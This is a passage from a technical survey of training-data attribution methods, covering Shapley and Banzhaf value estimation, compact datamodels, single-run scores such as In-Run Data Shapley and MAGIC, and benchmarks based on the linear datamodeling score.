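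A simple procedure can evaluate v for any subset S. It goes through the examples one at a time, with the sources of each fact grouped together, and tracks two numbers. The first, a, is 1 if every fact so far has a source in S. The second, b, is 1 if every earlier fact has a source in S but the current one doesn't have one yet. The procedure starts with a = 0 and b = 1. If the next example is in S, it adds b to a and then sets b to 0. Otherwise, it changes nothing. Before moving to the next fact, it sets b to a and then sets a to 0. After the last example, a equals v(S).

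In the running example with S = {1, 3}, the numbers (a, b) start at (0, 1) and become (1, 0) after example 1. Example 2 isn't in S, so they don't change. Moving on to Hay's birthplace makes them (0, 1), and example 3 makes them (1, 0), so v is 1. With S = {3}, neither source for the marriage is present, so moving on to the birthplace makes the numbers (0, 0), and they stay there after example 3.

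Each step multiplies the two numbers by a 2 × 2 matrix that depends on whether the example is present. The matrices contain at most eight numbers per example, or 240 for the behavior with 282 million terms. Heidari and colleagues use a datamodel of this form, called a *tensor train*, with larger matrices where necessary, and learn the matrices from training results.

If the examples are ordered so that sources of different facts are mixed together, the procedure must track several unfinished facts at once, and each one doubles how many numbers the procedure needs.

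Their other main datamodel, called *CP* after a standard way of decomposing tensors, doesn't depend on the order. It is a sum of products with one factor per example. The running example needs only two products:

v = z₃ − (1 − z₁)(1 − z₂)z₃

If every fact has more than one source, however, the number of products doubles with each additional fact, so ten facts would need 1,024.

### Tests of the compact datamodels

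Heidari and colleagues' chained-addition task has 24 groups of training data in the version with two relations per chain and three sources for each relation. The table shows the share of variance each datamodel left unexplained on new random subsets, after fitting to 512 or 1,024 training runs. The last column shows the typical error, after 1,024 runs, in predicting how the log-probability of the correct answer changes when all three groups for one relation are removed from the full training set.

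| Datamodel | Unexplained, 512 runs | Unexplained, 1,024 runs | Error for joint removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 69% | 67% | 2.74 |
| Quadratic | 47% | 35% | 2.13 |
| Cubic | 51% | 34% | 3.87 |
| Kernel | 39% | 26% | 2.10 |
| CP | 15% | 9% | 1.94 |
| Tensor train | 19% | 7% | 1.40 |

CP and the tensor train predicted better with 512 runs than the others did with 1,024. If the outcome were 0 or 1, the best possible cubic prediction would leave only 3 percent of the variance unexplained. The fitted cubic datamodel probably did so much worse because it had more than twice as many coefficients as training runs.

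Joint removals were harder for every datamodel to predict. An error of 1.40 in log-probability corresponds to a factor of about 4 in the probability of the correct answer, and an error of 2.74 to a factor of about 15. The training runs used random halves of the groups, and a random half almost never contains 21 of the 24 groups, so predicting a removal from the full set requires extrapolation. Extrapolation also helps explain why the cubic datamodel beat the linear one on random subsets but did worse on joint removals.

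That task was built to have strong interactions. The Qwen2-7B test on sport and music, which used ten groups of documents and 96 fine-tuning runs, was less favorable. The CP datamodel still beat the linear one, with an R² (share of variance explained) of 0.668 against 0.579. A quadratic datamodel reached only 0.565, while averaging CP datamodels of several sizes gave 0.734. The gain depends somewhat on the fitting procedure, since choosing the best of eight fits from different starting points gave 0.616. These figures are averages over 15 ways of dividing the same fine-tuning runs, so they don't show how much the gain would vary with new runs.

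Reducing a datamodel to one score per example can remove most of the benefit of learning interactions. On a task with eight groups, Heidari and colleagues compared each datamodel's own predictions with the sums of the Shapley values calculated from it. For new subsets of four groups, the kernel datamodel's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.738 with the actual results, but the sums had a correlation of only 0.386. For the tensor train, the correlation fell from 0.697 to 0.358. A plain linear datamodel, which has no interactions, had a correlation of 0.341 either way.

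### Where simpler datamodels do as well

The advantage of tensor networks, which include CP and the tensor train, depends on the task and on choosing the right structure. A third type, which arranges the groups in a tree, left 77 percent of the variance unexplained in the 24-group task after 1,024 runs, more than the linear datamodel did. When the task was to predict the activity of people wearing motion sensors, a polynomial datamodel did best with 128 observations, and the tensor train did best with 256 and 512. When the units were 500 candidate examples for a prompt of mathematics problems, the kernel datamodel had the lowest error with the larger sample.

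Simpler methods can also be better when the goal is an attribution score rather than a prediction. For a classifier trained on Qwen's internal representations, the typical error in the estimated Shapley values was 0.010 with the kernel datamodel and 0.055 with the tensor train. On news classification with a fine-tuned RoBERTa model, KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values directly, had a median relative error of 0.12 after 128 observations, compared with 0.33 for the tensor train, the lowest of the datamodels. But across all the sample sizes tested on that task, quadratic, cubic and kernel datamodels estimated the scores better overall than tensor networks.

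Choosing data doesn't always require accurate estimates of interactions either. In a task with 12 groups, where each chain needed three relations, the tensor train was much better at finding which three groups worked together. With the largest sample, its average precision, a measure of ranking quality from 0 to 1, was 0.76, compared with 0.32 for the cubic datamodel. But when Heidari and colleagues used each datamodel to choose the best set of four groups, the cubic, kernel and tensor-train datamodels all selected a set that covered every relation, for all ten chains. In the 24-group task, the tensor train's top-ranked set covered both relations for only eight of the ten chains after 1,024 runs, while the cubic and kernel datamodels' top-ranked sets did so for all ten. A datamodel can be good for choosing data if it ranks one complete set at the top, even if its predictions for most other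 subsets are poor.

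## Computing the scores

Three examples have eight subsets, so eight training runs are enough to calculate every score exactly. With 1,000 examples, the number of subsets has 302 digits. Leave-one-out effects need only one extra run per example and influence functions need none, but the Shapley and Banzhaf values average over all the subsets. Faster training would not solve this problem, because computing either value exactly is #P-hard in general, as Zhang and colleagues note in their work on nearest-neighbor classifiers. It is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a puzzle whose solutions are each easy to check, and nobody knows an efficient method for such problems.

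Practical methods therefore sample some of the subsets, switch to a simpler model whose scores can be calculated with a formula, or redefine the outcome so that one training run is enough to measure it.

### Sampling orders

The Shapley value is an average over orders of the training examples, so the simplest estimate averages over a random sample of those orders. *Permutation sampling* draws an order, trains on the first example, then on the first two, and so on, and credits each example with the change in the outcome when it is added. The credits in each order add up to the total effect, so the estimates do too.

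Jia and colleagues give the number of orders that guarantees a chosen accuracy. Let r be the range of the outcome, and measure the total error as the square root of the sum of squared errors over all n examples. The total error is at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, after

m = (2r²n/ε²) ln(2n/δ)

orders. Take an outcome between 0 and 1, a total error of at most 0.1 and a probability of 95 percent. With 1,000 examples, m is about 2.12 million. Each order takes 1,000 training runs, which makes 2.12 billion runs, or 67 years at one run per second. Even then, the guarantee allows a typical error of 0.003 per example, while the average score is only 0.001 if the total effect is 1.

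The bound is pessimistic because it allows every marginal contribution to swing between −1 and 1. Suppose instead that the outcome is 0 or 1, that extra data never lowers it, and that the total effect is 1. Exactly one example then gets the whole credit in each order, so sampling an order is like rolling a die with 1,000 faces, and the Shapley values are the chances of the faces. After only 100 rolls, the typical total error is already down to 0.1. But to know the score of an average example to within about 10 percent, one has to see its face about 100 times, which takes about 100,000 orders and up to 100 million runs. (Repeated halving would find the decisive example in each order with about ten runs, but that shortcut works only for outcomes of this kind.)

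Some models can learn one example at a time without being retrained from scratch. Jia and colleagues point out that a single pass through an ordering of the examples then gives all the marginal contributions for that ordering, which reduces the number of training runs from 2.12 billion to 2.12 million.

Ghorbani and Zou reduce the number of training runs by stopping partway through each order. A model trained on 900 examples usually performs about as well as one trained on 1,000, so adding the last hundred examples in an order changes the outcome little. Their *truncated Monte Carlo* method stops once the outcome is within a set tolerance of v(N) and gives the remaining examples a credit of 0 for that order. If it typically stops after 100 of 1,000 examples, it avoids nine-tenths of the training runs.

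In the running example, truncation causes no error, because the outcome can't change once it has reached 1. In general, though, it introduces an error that more sampling does not remove. If a mislabeled example late in the order would have lowered the outcome and a good one would then have restored it, truncation gives both 0. The estimates still add up to the total effect, to within the tolerance, so checking their sum would not reveal this error.

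Jia and colleagues also adapt *group testing*, a technique for finding defective items by testing them in pools. Their method trains on random subsets and uses each outcome to compare every example in the subset with every example outside it. It draws subsets of size s with probability proportional to 1/s + 1/(n − s). With this sampling, the outcomes of subsets that contain i but not j, minus those of subsets that contain j but not i, average to φᵢ − φⱼ times a known factor. These differences and the total effect determine all the scores.

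The number of runs grows roughly as n(log n)² for group testing, compared with n² log n for permutation sampling, but the advantage appears only with larger datasets. For 1,000 examples and the accuracy above, Jia and colleagues' bound is still about 1.4 billion runs. For a million examples, group testing needs about 5 trillion runs, over 600 times fewer than permutation sampling.

### Reusing every run for the Banzhaf value

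Permutation sampling uses each pair of neighboring runs to update one example's score. Wang and Jia's *maximum sample reuse* method for the Banzhaf value uses every run to score every example. It trains the model on random subsets that include each example with probability 1/2. Example i's score is the average outcome of the runs that include it minus the average outcome of the runs that don't.

In the running example, the four subsets that contain example 1 have outcomes 0, 0, 1 and 1, which average 1/2. The four without it have outcomes 0, 0, 0 and 1, which average 1/4. The difference, 1/4, is example 1's Banzhaf value. The same calculation for example 3 gives 3/4 − 0 = 3/4.

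The method works because the presence of example i is independent of which others are present. The subsets with i and the subsets without it therefore have the same mix of other examples on average, so the difference between them reflects only the effect of i. The Shapley value gives each subset size the same total weight, which breaks this independence. Drawing a probability t at random and then including each example with probability t produces these weights. But a subset that contains i probably came from a high t, so it tends to contain more of the other examples too. The difference in averages would then credit i with some of their effect. In the running example, it would give example 1 a score of 1/2 instead of 1/6.

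Wang and Jia prove that no other way of drawing subsets makes the method work for the Shapley value. One can reweight the outcomes by subset size, but the weights become so extreme that the calculation is numerically unstable for large n. They also state that the Banzhaf value is the only semivalue that allows full reuse. This is slightly too strong, because if each example is included independently with probability w, the same subtraction gives the weighted Banzhaf value for any w strictly between 0 and 1. More subsets are needed when w is close to 0 or 1. At w = 0.95, only about one subset in 20 lacks a given example.

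To get every score within ε of its exact value, maximum sample reuse needs a number of runs proportional to (1/ε²) log(n/δ), which grows only logarithmically with the size of the training set. Estimating each example's marginal contributions separately takes about n times as many. Wang and Jia also prove that any method needs a number of runs at least proportional to 1/ε.

| Method | Score | Runs that guarantee a total error of 0.1 for 1,000 examples |
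|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | Shapley | 2.1 billion |
| Group testing | Shapley | 1.4 billion |
| Maximum sample reuse | Banzhaf | about 2.1 million |

The last figure comes from the same kind of bound as the first, assuming that each example is in half of the sampled subsets. When Wang and Jia compared the methods on handwritten digits, the Banzhaf ranking also stabilized much faster than the Shapley rankings from permutation sampling and group testing.

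The weakness of maximum sample reuse is that other examples' effects add noise to each score. In a finite sample, example i will by chance appear more often with some examples than with others, so its score includes part of their effects.

### Shapley values by regression

Regression can adjust for the other examples. The Shapley values are the coefficients of the additive function that best predicts v under a particular weighting of subsets, with their sum fixed at the total effect. *KernelSHAP*, which people mostly use to explain which inputs a model relied on, estimates these coefficients from a sample of subsets. Applied to training examples, it trains a model on each sampled subset, fits an additive function to the results by weighted least squares, and uses the coefficients as estimates of the Shapley values.

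With three examples, the weights of the six subsets other than the empty and full sets are all equal. If the two copies in the running example each score a, example 3 must score 1 − 2a. The squared errors then add up to

12a² − 4a + 1

which is smallest at a = 1/6, the Shapley value.

Sampling errors arise because an additive prediction can't fit the interactions. If the sample missed only the subset {3}, the scores (0, 0, 1) would fit the remaining five outcomes perfectly, and the copies would appear worthless. If v were additive, about as many runs as there are examples would be enough to recover the scores exactly.

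The weights favor very small and very large subsets, in the same proportions as group testing. With 1,000 examples, about 39 percent of the runs sampled in these proportions use subsets that contain at most ten examples or leave out at most ten. A behavior that depends on many examples at once will be absent from nearly all the runs on the small subsets.

In a test on news classification, Heidari and colleagues found that KernelSHAP estimated Shapley values more accurately than any datamodel. To get exact scores for comparison, they divided the training data into eight groups and fine-tuned RoBERTa on all 256 combinations. They repeated this for six sizes of adapter (the small set of added weights that fine-tuning adjusts) and three random seeds, for a total of 4,608 runs. Each estimator was then given only 128 of the 256 outcomes. The table shows the median error relative to the size of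 the exact scores.

| Estimator | Error for Banzhaf | Error for Shapley |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum sample reuse | 0.226 | – |
| KernelSHAP | – | 0.123 |
| Linear datamodel | 0.170 | 0.356 |
| Quadratic datamodel | 0.201 | 0.372 |
| Kernel datamodel | 0.172 | 0.337 |
| CP datamodel | 0.174 | 0.336 |
| Tensor-train datamodel | 0.163 | 0.329 |

All five datamodels did better than maximum sample reuse on the Banzhaf value. Even the linear one did, probably because regression removes the effect of chance differences in which other groups were present. KernelSHAP did better than the datamodels on the Shapley value, probably because it weights subsets as the Shapley value does, while the datamodels minimize average error over the sampled subsets and can be inaccurate on very small and very large ones. The test is weak evidence about larger problems, since its 128 runs covered half of all the subsets.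 With 24 groups, covering half would take over eight million runs.

### Exact scores for nearest-neighbor models

The scores have a formula for a few kinds of model. One is the k-nearest-neighbor classifier, because "training" it on a subset only means finding the k members closest to the test point.

Let the outcome be the number of correct labels among the k nearest members of S, divided by k. Number the examples from nearest to farthest, and let mᵢ be 1 if example i has the correct label and 0 otherwise. If n is at least k, the Shapley values are

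φₙ = mₙ/n

φᵢ = φᵢ₊₁ + [(mᵢ − mᵢ₊₁)/k] × [min(k, i)/i]

Zhang and colleagues credit the first algorithm for this case to a 2019 paper by Jia and others. The recursion works because examples i and i + 1 are adjacent in the ranking, so swapping one for the other changes the outcome only if their labels differ and fewer than k nearer examples are present. Under the Shapley weights, the number of nearer examples present is equally likely to be anything from 0 to i − 1, so it is below k with probability min(k, i)/i. The farthest example counts only if fewer than k of the others are present, which happens with probability k/n.

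If k = 1 and three examples have correct, wrong and correct labels, from nearest to farthest, the third scores 1/3. The second scores 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6, because its wrong label does harm when the first is missing. The first scores −1/6 + 1 = 5/6, and the scores add up to 1. For a large dataset, the calculation takes one sort and one pass through the list per test point, and it has no sampling error.

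The calculation is harder if the outcome is whether the majority vote is correct. Zhang and colleagues prove that finding exact Banzhaf values is #P-hard even for this simple classifier when neighbors' votes can have different weights. The difficulty comes from very large weights, however. If W is the largest possible total weight of k neighbors and n is the size of the dataset, their algorithm takes time proportional to Wkn². When all votes count equally, it takes about nk² steps, which is linear in n. With a million examples and k = 5, it takes on the order of 25 million steps per test point.

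The algorithm is a *dynamic program* that counts subsets without listing them. Example i matters only when it would be among the k nearest and its vote would change the result. For the examples nearer than i, one table holds the number of subsets with each size and each margin between correct and wrong votes. Adding the next example to the table takes one addition per entry, because every subset either includes it or doesn't. A similar table covers the examples farther away. If a subset already has k or more members, example i pushes out the kth nearest, so the algorithm also tracks whether that example's label was correct. Combining the two tables gives the number of subsets in which i would change the result, and dividing by 2ⁿ⁻¹ gives the size of i's Banzhaf value.

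People who want scores for a neural network sometimes run these algorithms on the network's internal representations, using the nearest-neighbor classifier as a stand-in. Jia, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Scalability vs. Utility*, found that Shapley values computed this way worked about as well as those from much slower methods for tasks such as finding wrong labels and choosing which data to keep. This supports using the stand-in for such tasks. A wrong label surrounded by correct ones is easy to spot with almost any classifier that uses the same representations.

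It is much weaker support for using the scores to explain what the network did. Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024) object in *Data Shapley in One Training Run* that it is unclear how closely such a stand-in resembles the original learning procedure, or how to interpret its scores. The scores are exact for the stand-in's outcome function, not the network's. If the network learned its representations from the same data, removing examples would change the representations too, but the stand-in keeps them fixed. A vote among neighbors also can't chain two facts together, so in the running example it couldn't work out Showing from Russ's marriage and Hay's birthplace.

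### Ignoring distant examples

*Local Shapley* extends locality to other models. For each test point, it defines a support set of training examples that can affect the prediction, such as those in the test point's leaf of a decision tree or within a few links of it in a network. If examples outside the support set never affect the outcome, they are null players, and the Shapley values calculated within the set are exact. A support set of ten examples has 1,024 subsets, however large the dataset is.

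Support sets for different test points often overlap. If two sets of ten share eight examples, they have 256 subsets in common, so covering both takes 1,792 training runs instead of 2,048. The method trains on each distinct subset once and reuses the result for every support set that contains it. *Local Shapley* proves that no correct algorithm can use fewer runs. For larger support sets, a sampling version reuses runs in the same way.

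In most models, distant examples have some effect. Suppose the presence of a distant example u can change the marginal contribution of example i by at most ℓ(u). The error in the score of i is then at most half the sum of ℓ(u) over all distant examples. The sum is halved because each u comes before i in only half of the orders.

The choice of support set can hide redundancy. *Local Shapley* chooses the set using a reference model trained on the full dataset, in which a backup example may have no role. In the three-point case above with k = 1, a support set containing only the nearest example would give scores of (1, 0, 0) instead of (5/6, −1/6, 1/3). The third example loses all its credit because the first makes it redundant in the full dataset. The approach also suits some models better than others. *Local Shapley* reports tests on nearest-neighbor classifiers, support vector machines, decision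 trees and graph neural networks, and acknowledges that densely connected models may not have this kind of locality. In a language model, for example, every training document changes weights that all answers share.

### Scores from a single training run

Even a hundred training runs may be infeasible for large models. Wang, Mittal and colleagues avoid retraining by changing the outcome function. Their method, *In-Run Data Shapley*, treats each step of a training run as a separate game among the examples in that step's batch, then adds up each example's scores over the run.

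At each step, ordinary gradient descent moves the parameters by −η Σ ∇ℓⱼ, where η is the learning rate and the sum runs over the batch. Let L be the loss on the answer of interest. For a subset S of the batch, the outcome is how much L would fall in this step if only the examples in S contributed to the update. Because the steps are small, the gradient of L gives a good approximation:

fall in L ≈ η Σ ∇L · ∇ℓⱼ, summed over the members of S

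This is additive, so the Shapley value of example i for the step is simply its own term:

η ∇L · ∇ℓᵢ

An example gets credit when its gradient points in the same direction as the gradient of L, so that learning from the example also improves the answer. Adding the curvature of L makes the score

η ∇L · ∇ℓᵢ − (η²/2) ∇ℓᵢᵀ H Σ ∇ℓⱼ

where H is the Hessian of L and the sum again runs over the whole batch, including i. The extra part contains an interaction for each pair of examples in the batch, and the Shapley value splits it equally between them. If L curves upward and the batch contains two copies of an example, each copy scores less than it would have alone.

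On the language model GPT-2, the simpler formula was typically within 10 percent of the actual change in loss at a step, and the formula that includes curvature was typically within 4 percent. In the version of their paper published in 2025, Wang and colleagues also report a rank correlation above 0.94 for the simpler formula.

The method is fast because it doesn't build a separate gradient for each example. In a basic layer of a network, an example's gradient is the product of two much shorter vectors, the layer's input and the error signal that comes back from its output. The dot product of two examples' gradients is therefore the dot product of their inputs times the dot product of their error signals. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this replaces a dot product over a million numbers with two over 1,000 each. Training already computes both vectors, which is why the first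 formula caused almost no slowdown in Wang and colleagues' measurements. The version with curvature took about twice as long as ordinary training.

### This run or a new one

Apart from approximation error, the scores add up to the total drop in the loss during the run. But v measures a different effect. Every step starts from the parameters that the full dataset produced, so the scores don't reflect how the model would have developed without a given example.

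Suppose training takes one example per step, in a single pass. Each step then has only one player, which gets all the credit for the change in that step. The result resembles a single row of the table of orders for the Shapley value. If the model sees example 1, then 3, then 2, example 3 gets nearly all the credit, because the loss on "Showing" doesn't fall much until the model has seen both facts. Example 1 supplied the other fact that the answer depends on, and it could have received the credit in a different order.

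Sensitivity to order can also be an advantage. When the model learned a fact from the earlier of two copies, the scores can reflect that, which v can't do. The method therefore suits questions about the history of the deployed model. It doesn't predict the effect of deletion, because the early copy could have a high score even though the model would have learned the same fact from the later one. Wang and colleagues recommend retraining when the question concerns the learning procedure in general.

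In their main experiments, Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 on the Pile, a large text collection, with the copyrighted parts removed. For a passage of mathematics, text from general web pages helped in the first few steps, then quickly turned harmful, and its contribution eventually approached zero. Scientific papers from arXiv received a far larger share of the credit than their share of the data. They suggest that general text teaches basic language early in training and specialized text matters more afterward. An influence function evaluated at the final parameters would miss this change.

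About 16 percent of the training texts had negative scores for general performance, although the Pile had already been filtered several times. When Wang and colleagues removed these texts and trained again, the model reached the same test loss in about 25 percent fewer steps. So scores from one run can help researchers choose data for the next, even though they don't measure the effect of retraining.

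They also asked GPT-4 to rewrite a training text in several ways and ranked about 320,000 texts by their contribution to each rewrite. When the rewrite shared only the original's topic, the original still ranked about 142nd on average, while a measure based on shared words ranked it about 20,900th. Wang and colleagues argue that data owners may deserve payment even when a model's output doesn't resemble their work. The ranking suggests that the original was unusually relevant, but a text can rank high among 320,000 and still deserve only a tiny share of the credit.

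The answers of interest have to be available before training starts, unless someone saves intermediate versions of the model. The formulas also assume plain gradient descent, but most large models use Adam, an optimizer that rescales each parameter's update using a running record of past gradients. Wang and colleagues used the plain formulas as an approximation for Adam.

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, argue that this approximation is poor. Under Adam, they report a correlation of about 0.11 between the plain formulas' scores and true contributions, but also a figure of 0.74 for agreement with measured changes in the outcome. Their version holds Adam's running record fixed within each step, which makes the update approximately additive again. Its scores had a correlation above 0.99 with the measured changes, and it ran at about 95 percent of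 normal training speed. When the query repeated part of a training text word for word, that text had an average rank of 3.4 with the new formulas and 166 with the plain ones.

Ding and colleagues also estimated Shapley values by truncated Monte Carlo under each optimizer and found a correlation of 0.06 between the two sets. They conclude that an example's value depends on the optimizer. That is plausible, but the low correlation is weak evidence for it, because Shapley estimates disagreed as much in Wang and Jia's experiment on CIFAR-10 when only the random seed changed.

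## Tests on randomly removed data

Most comparisons of attribution methods use the same experiment. Researchers remove random parts of the training data, retrain, and check whether the scores predicted the results. They usually report the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which they calculate for one query as follows:

1. Draw random subsets of the training data, all of the same size.
2. Train a model on each subset and record the outcome for the query, such as its loss.
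3. For each subset, add up the method's scores for the examples in it.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between these sums and the outcomes.

The final LDS is usually an average over many queries. A score of 1 means the sums rank the subsets in exactly the right order, and a score of 0 is no better than guessing.

The test requires many training runs. In their work on inverse Hessians, Wang and colleagues used 100 random halves of each dataset and retrained on each half with several random seeds, which took 1,000 fine-tuning runs for GPT-2 alone. The repeated runs matter because noise limits the score even a perfect method could get. If a method predicts the expected outcome of every subset exactly, and the noise variance is r times the variance due to the data, its correlation with single runs will be about 1/√(1 + r). With the ratio of 3.43 that Vary and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10,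 this limit is 0.48 for one run per subset and 0.77 for an average of five. An LDS of 0.4 could therefore be close to the limit in one study and far below it in another.

### What a high score means

Two things determine the score: how good the individual scores are, and how nearly additive the outcome is. The relationship is simplest for an ordinary correlation when each example stays in the training set independently with probability a. Let x be the list of scores and θ the coefficients of the best additive prediction, which are the heights gᵢ(a) of the marginal-contribution curves. Let R² be the share of the variance that this best prediction explains. Then

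correlation = cos(x, θ) × R

The cosine is 1 if the scores are proportional to θ and smaller otherwise. The formula holds because the covariance between Σ xᵢzᵢ and v is the sum of xᵢ Cov(zᵢ, v), and each Cov(zᵢ, v) is a(1 − a)θᵢ. No method that adds up scores can do better than R, however much computation it uses.

The table gives the correlations for exact scores in the running example.

| Probability that each example stays | Leave-one-out | Shapley | Banzhaf | Highest possible (R) |
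|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.96 |

The Banzhaf value performs best when half the data is removed, and leave-one-out performs best when a tenth is removed. Which rule performs best can therefore depend on how much data the test removes.

Leave-one-out gets 0.95 in the second row even though it wrongly predicts that deleting both copies would change nothing. Both copies are missing from only one subset in 100, so the mistake barely affects the correlation. Such mistakes are even harder to detect in larger datasets. If a test removes 1 percent of the data at random, both members of a given pair are missing from about one subset in 10,000, so a test with 300 subsets has about a 3 percent chance of ever removing them together. Random halves expose pairs better, since a quarter of them lack both members. But if a document has ten copies,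 only one random half in 1,024 lacks all of them, so someone who plans to delete all ten learns little from a high LDS.

The test also doesn't measure whether the scores are the right size. Doubling every score leaves the ranking of the sums unchanged. So does adding the same number to every score, because all the subsets contain the same number of examples. A method could get a perfect LDS with scores that add up to ten times the total effect, so a data market can't use the test to check whether the scores would make sensible payments.

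### Linear datamodels and TRAK

The linear datamodels of Ilyas and colleagues (2022) predict the effects of random removals well because researchers fit them to the results of such removals. However, this takes hundreds of thousands of training runs for each new model, and few people have the computing power for that.

Park, Georgiev and colleagues introduced *TRAK* in 2023 to make similar predictions with far fewer models. TRAK treats a trained network as approximately linear in its parameters. It calculates a gradient for each training example, compresses the gradients into much shorter vectors by random projection, and applies a formula like the influence function to them. Averaging over several trained models makes the scores more reliable. Park and colleagues reported that TRAK, using only a handful of trained models, could match methods that train thousands.

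Later studies often compare new methods with TRAK and with EK-FAC, an approximation of the Hessian that handles each layer of the network separately. In *MAGIC*'s tests, both usually had an LDS below 0.4. An ordinary correlation of 0.4 corresponds to explaining 16 percent of the variance.

### Differentiating through the whole training run

The standard influence function assumes that training has reached a minimum. MAGIC drops this assumption by treating the training run as a single calculation that takes a weight for each example and produces the outcome. It then computes the exact derivative of the outcome with respect to each weight.

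The method works backward from the end of training, starting with the slope of the outcome with respect to the final parameters. At each step, it calculates how much the weight of each example in the batch affected the outcome through that step. It also calculates how a small change in the parameters before the step would have affected the outcome, and passes this slope back to the previous step. An example's influence is the sum of its effects over all the steps that used it.

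A model with one parameter makes this easier to follow. Suppose the model sees each number xᵢ once and updates its parameter by

θ ← θ − ηwᵢ(θ − xᵢ)

where η is the learning rate and wᵢ is the example's weight, normally 1. If the outcome is the final value of θ, and m more steps follow the one that uses xᵢ, the slope with respect to wᵢ is

−η(θ − xᵢ)(1 − η)ᵐ

with θ taken just before the model sees xᵢ. The first part is the example's original push on the parameter, and (1 − η)ᵐ is the fraction that survives later training. With η = 0.1, about 35 percent of the push survives ten more steps. In this model, the slope gives the exact effect of removing one example. It is not exact for two, because removing a later example also lets more of the earlier one's push survive.

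A full-sized run has too many intermediate states to keep in memory, so the algorithm saves a few and recalculates the others as needed. According to *MAGIC*, attributing one query takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. For a single CIFAR-10 image, this took about 15 minutes on one processor, and TRAK and EK-FAC were 20 to 100 times slower. But MAGIC needs a new backward pass for every query, while the total computation for TRAK and EK-FAC hardly grows with the number of queries.

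MAGIC predicted the effects of removing data far more accurately than earlier methods. When a random 1 percent of the CIFAR-10 training images were removed, its LDS was 0.96, compared with about 0.25 for the earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned to follow instructions, its LDS was 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes in loss, while the scores from TRAK and EK-FAC were not of the right order of magnitude.

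Some of this advantage may come from how the test handles randomness. *MAGIC* retrains with the same initial weights and data order as the original run because it aims to explain one particular model. TRAK and EK-FAC were designed to predict how new models would behave on average. Averaging MAGIC's scores over many seeds would also predict this average behavior, but the compute required would grow in proportion to the number of seeds.

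MAGIC's LDS fell as the share of removed data rose from 1 percent to 20 percent. This is expected because MAGIC measures a slope at the full training set, and interactions matter more as more data is removed. At 1 percent, a better additive method could have improved the score very little.

The method also needs a training procedure in which small changes in the weights have smooth effects, and many standard procedures don't meet this requirement. One remedy is to train normally for a few hundred steps and start the attribution from there. The scores then leave out whatever the model learned from the data in those first steps.

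### Many queries with fewer passes

*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation needed to attribute many queries. Because differentiation is linear, one backward pass can measure the influence of every training example on any weighted combination of queries. The paper's methods choose a limited number of combinations and use the results to estimate each example's influence on each query. Each backward pass also requires a forward pass through the training run to determine how its result relates to the individual queries.

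MAGE was designed to reproduce the full table of influences as closely as possible, and SPELL to get the highest LDS. Both were tested with 500 queries and 300 retrained models for each removal size. The language model had 92 million parameters and was fine-tuned on 2,048 passages of children's stories.

| Method | Backward passes | CIFAR-10, 1% removed | CIFAR-10, 5% removed | Stories, 1% removed | Stories, 5% removed |
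|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 500 | 0.909 | 0.778 | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| SPELL | 100 | 0.454 | 0.371 | 0.545 | 0.549 |
| MAGE | 100 | 0.343 | 0.257 | 0.434 | 0.435 |
| SPELL | 50 | 0.335 | 0.270 | 0.393 | 0.395 |

SPELL therefore reached about half of MAGIC's LDS with a fifth of the passes. It still did better than the other low-compute methods that Chen and colleagues tried, such as measuring random combinations of queries.

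With 100 passes on CIFAR-10, MAGE reproduced the table of influences with an error of only 16 percent, but its LDS was 0.34. The two measures differ because some queries are much more sensitive to the training data than others. Those queries dominate the error in the table, whereas LDS counts every query equally. MAGE's accuracy matters more for valuing data by its total effect, and SPELL's for explaining each answer.

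Interactions also hurt MAGIC's predictions more in some settings than in others. Removing 5 percent of the training data instead of 1 percent lowered its LDS on CIFAR-10 but did not change it for the language model. This is probably because fine-tuning changed an already trained model only a little, so the effects of different passages remained nearly additive.

### When the training recipe or the seed changes

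Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, tested MAGIC on language models trained from scratch on a mixture of web text and arithmetic. It failed on a full training run of an 86-million-parameter model, where about 45 percent of the scores were not finite numbers. The slopes grew by 0.4 to 0.5 percent with each step backward. Over 30,518 steps, even 0.4 percent compounds to a factor of about 10⁵³, while the usual 32-bit number format can't go above about 10³⁸.

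When Lee and colleagues capped the slopes, every score was finite, but the LDS was only 0.22 with one seed and 0.17 with another. Each figure comes from 12 subsets, and neither is clearly different from chance.

The method worked much better on short stretches of training. A 152-million-parameter model was trained for 100 more steps from each of four saved versions, and only the data used in those steps was scored. The median LDS was 0.86 in the stretch where the model was beginning to solve the test problems and 0.99 in the other three. A simpler method, which multiplies the gradients of the training text and the query at the start of the stretch, scored between −0.08 and 0.21 across six stretches.

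The accuracy depended heavily on the settings. These are results for the smaller model, where a block is 512 tokens of text:

| Blocks per step | Steps | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 25 | 0.97 to 0.99 |
| 128 | 100 | 0.85 |
| 256 | 100 | 0.57 to 0.94 |
| 256 | 200 | 0.28 |
| 256 | 400 | −0.08 |

Longer stretches clearly did worse at 256 blocks per step. The effect of batch size is harder to judge because the runs with the largest batches were also the shortest. The scores were not finite without a small damping term in the optimizer, but the model never learned the arithmetic when the damping was much stronger.

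Even the accurate rankings did not hold in other runs. When Lee and colleagues changed the seed, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was between 0.00 and 0.08. When they kept the same blocks but changed the batch size, optimizer or damping, it was between −0.01 and 0.09. The top 5 percent of blocks in two runs overlapped about as much as they would by chance. A block's score may therefore be almost exactly right for one model but useless for predicting the block's effect in the next. If v means the average outcome over many runs, scores from a single run are a poor estimate of an example's responsibility.

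Patterns across types of data were more stable. For most of the learning period, worked arithmetic examples appeared more than twice as often as expected among both the most helpful 5 percent of blocks and the most harmful 5 percent. Their average score was close to zero because the positive and negative scores nearly canceled. Yet when Lee and colleagues deleted all the worked examples and continued training, the model solved none of the 200 test problems, compared with an average of 148 after random deletions of the same size.

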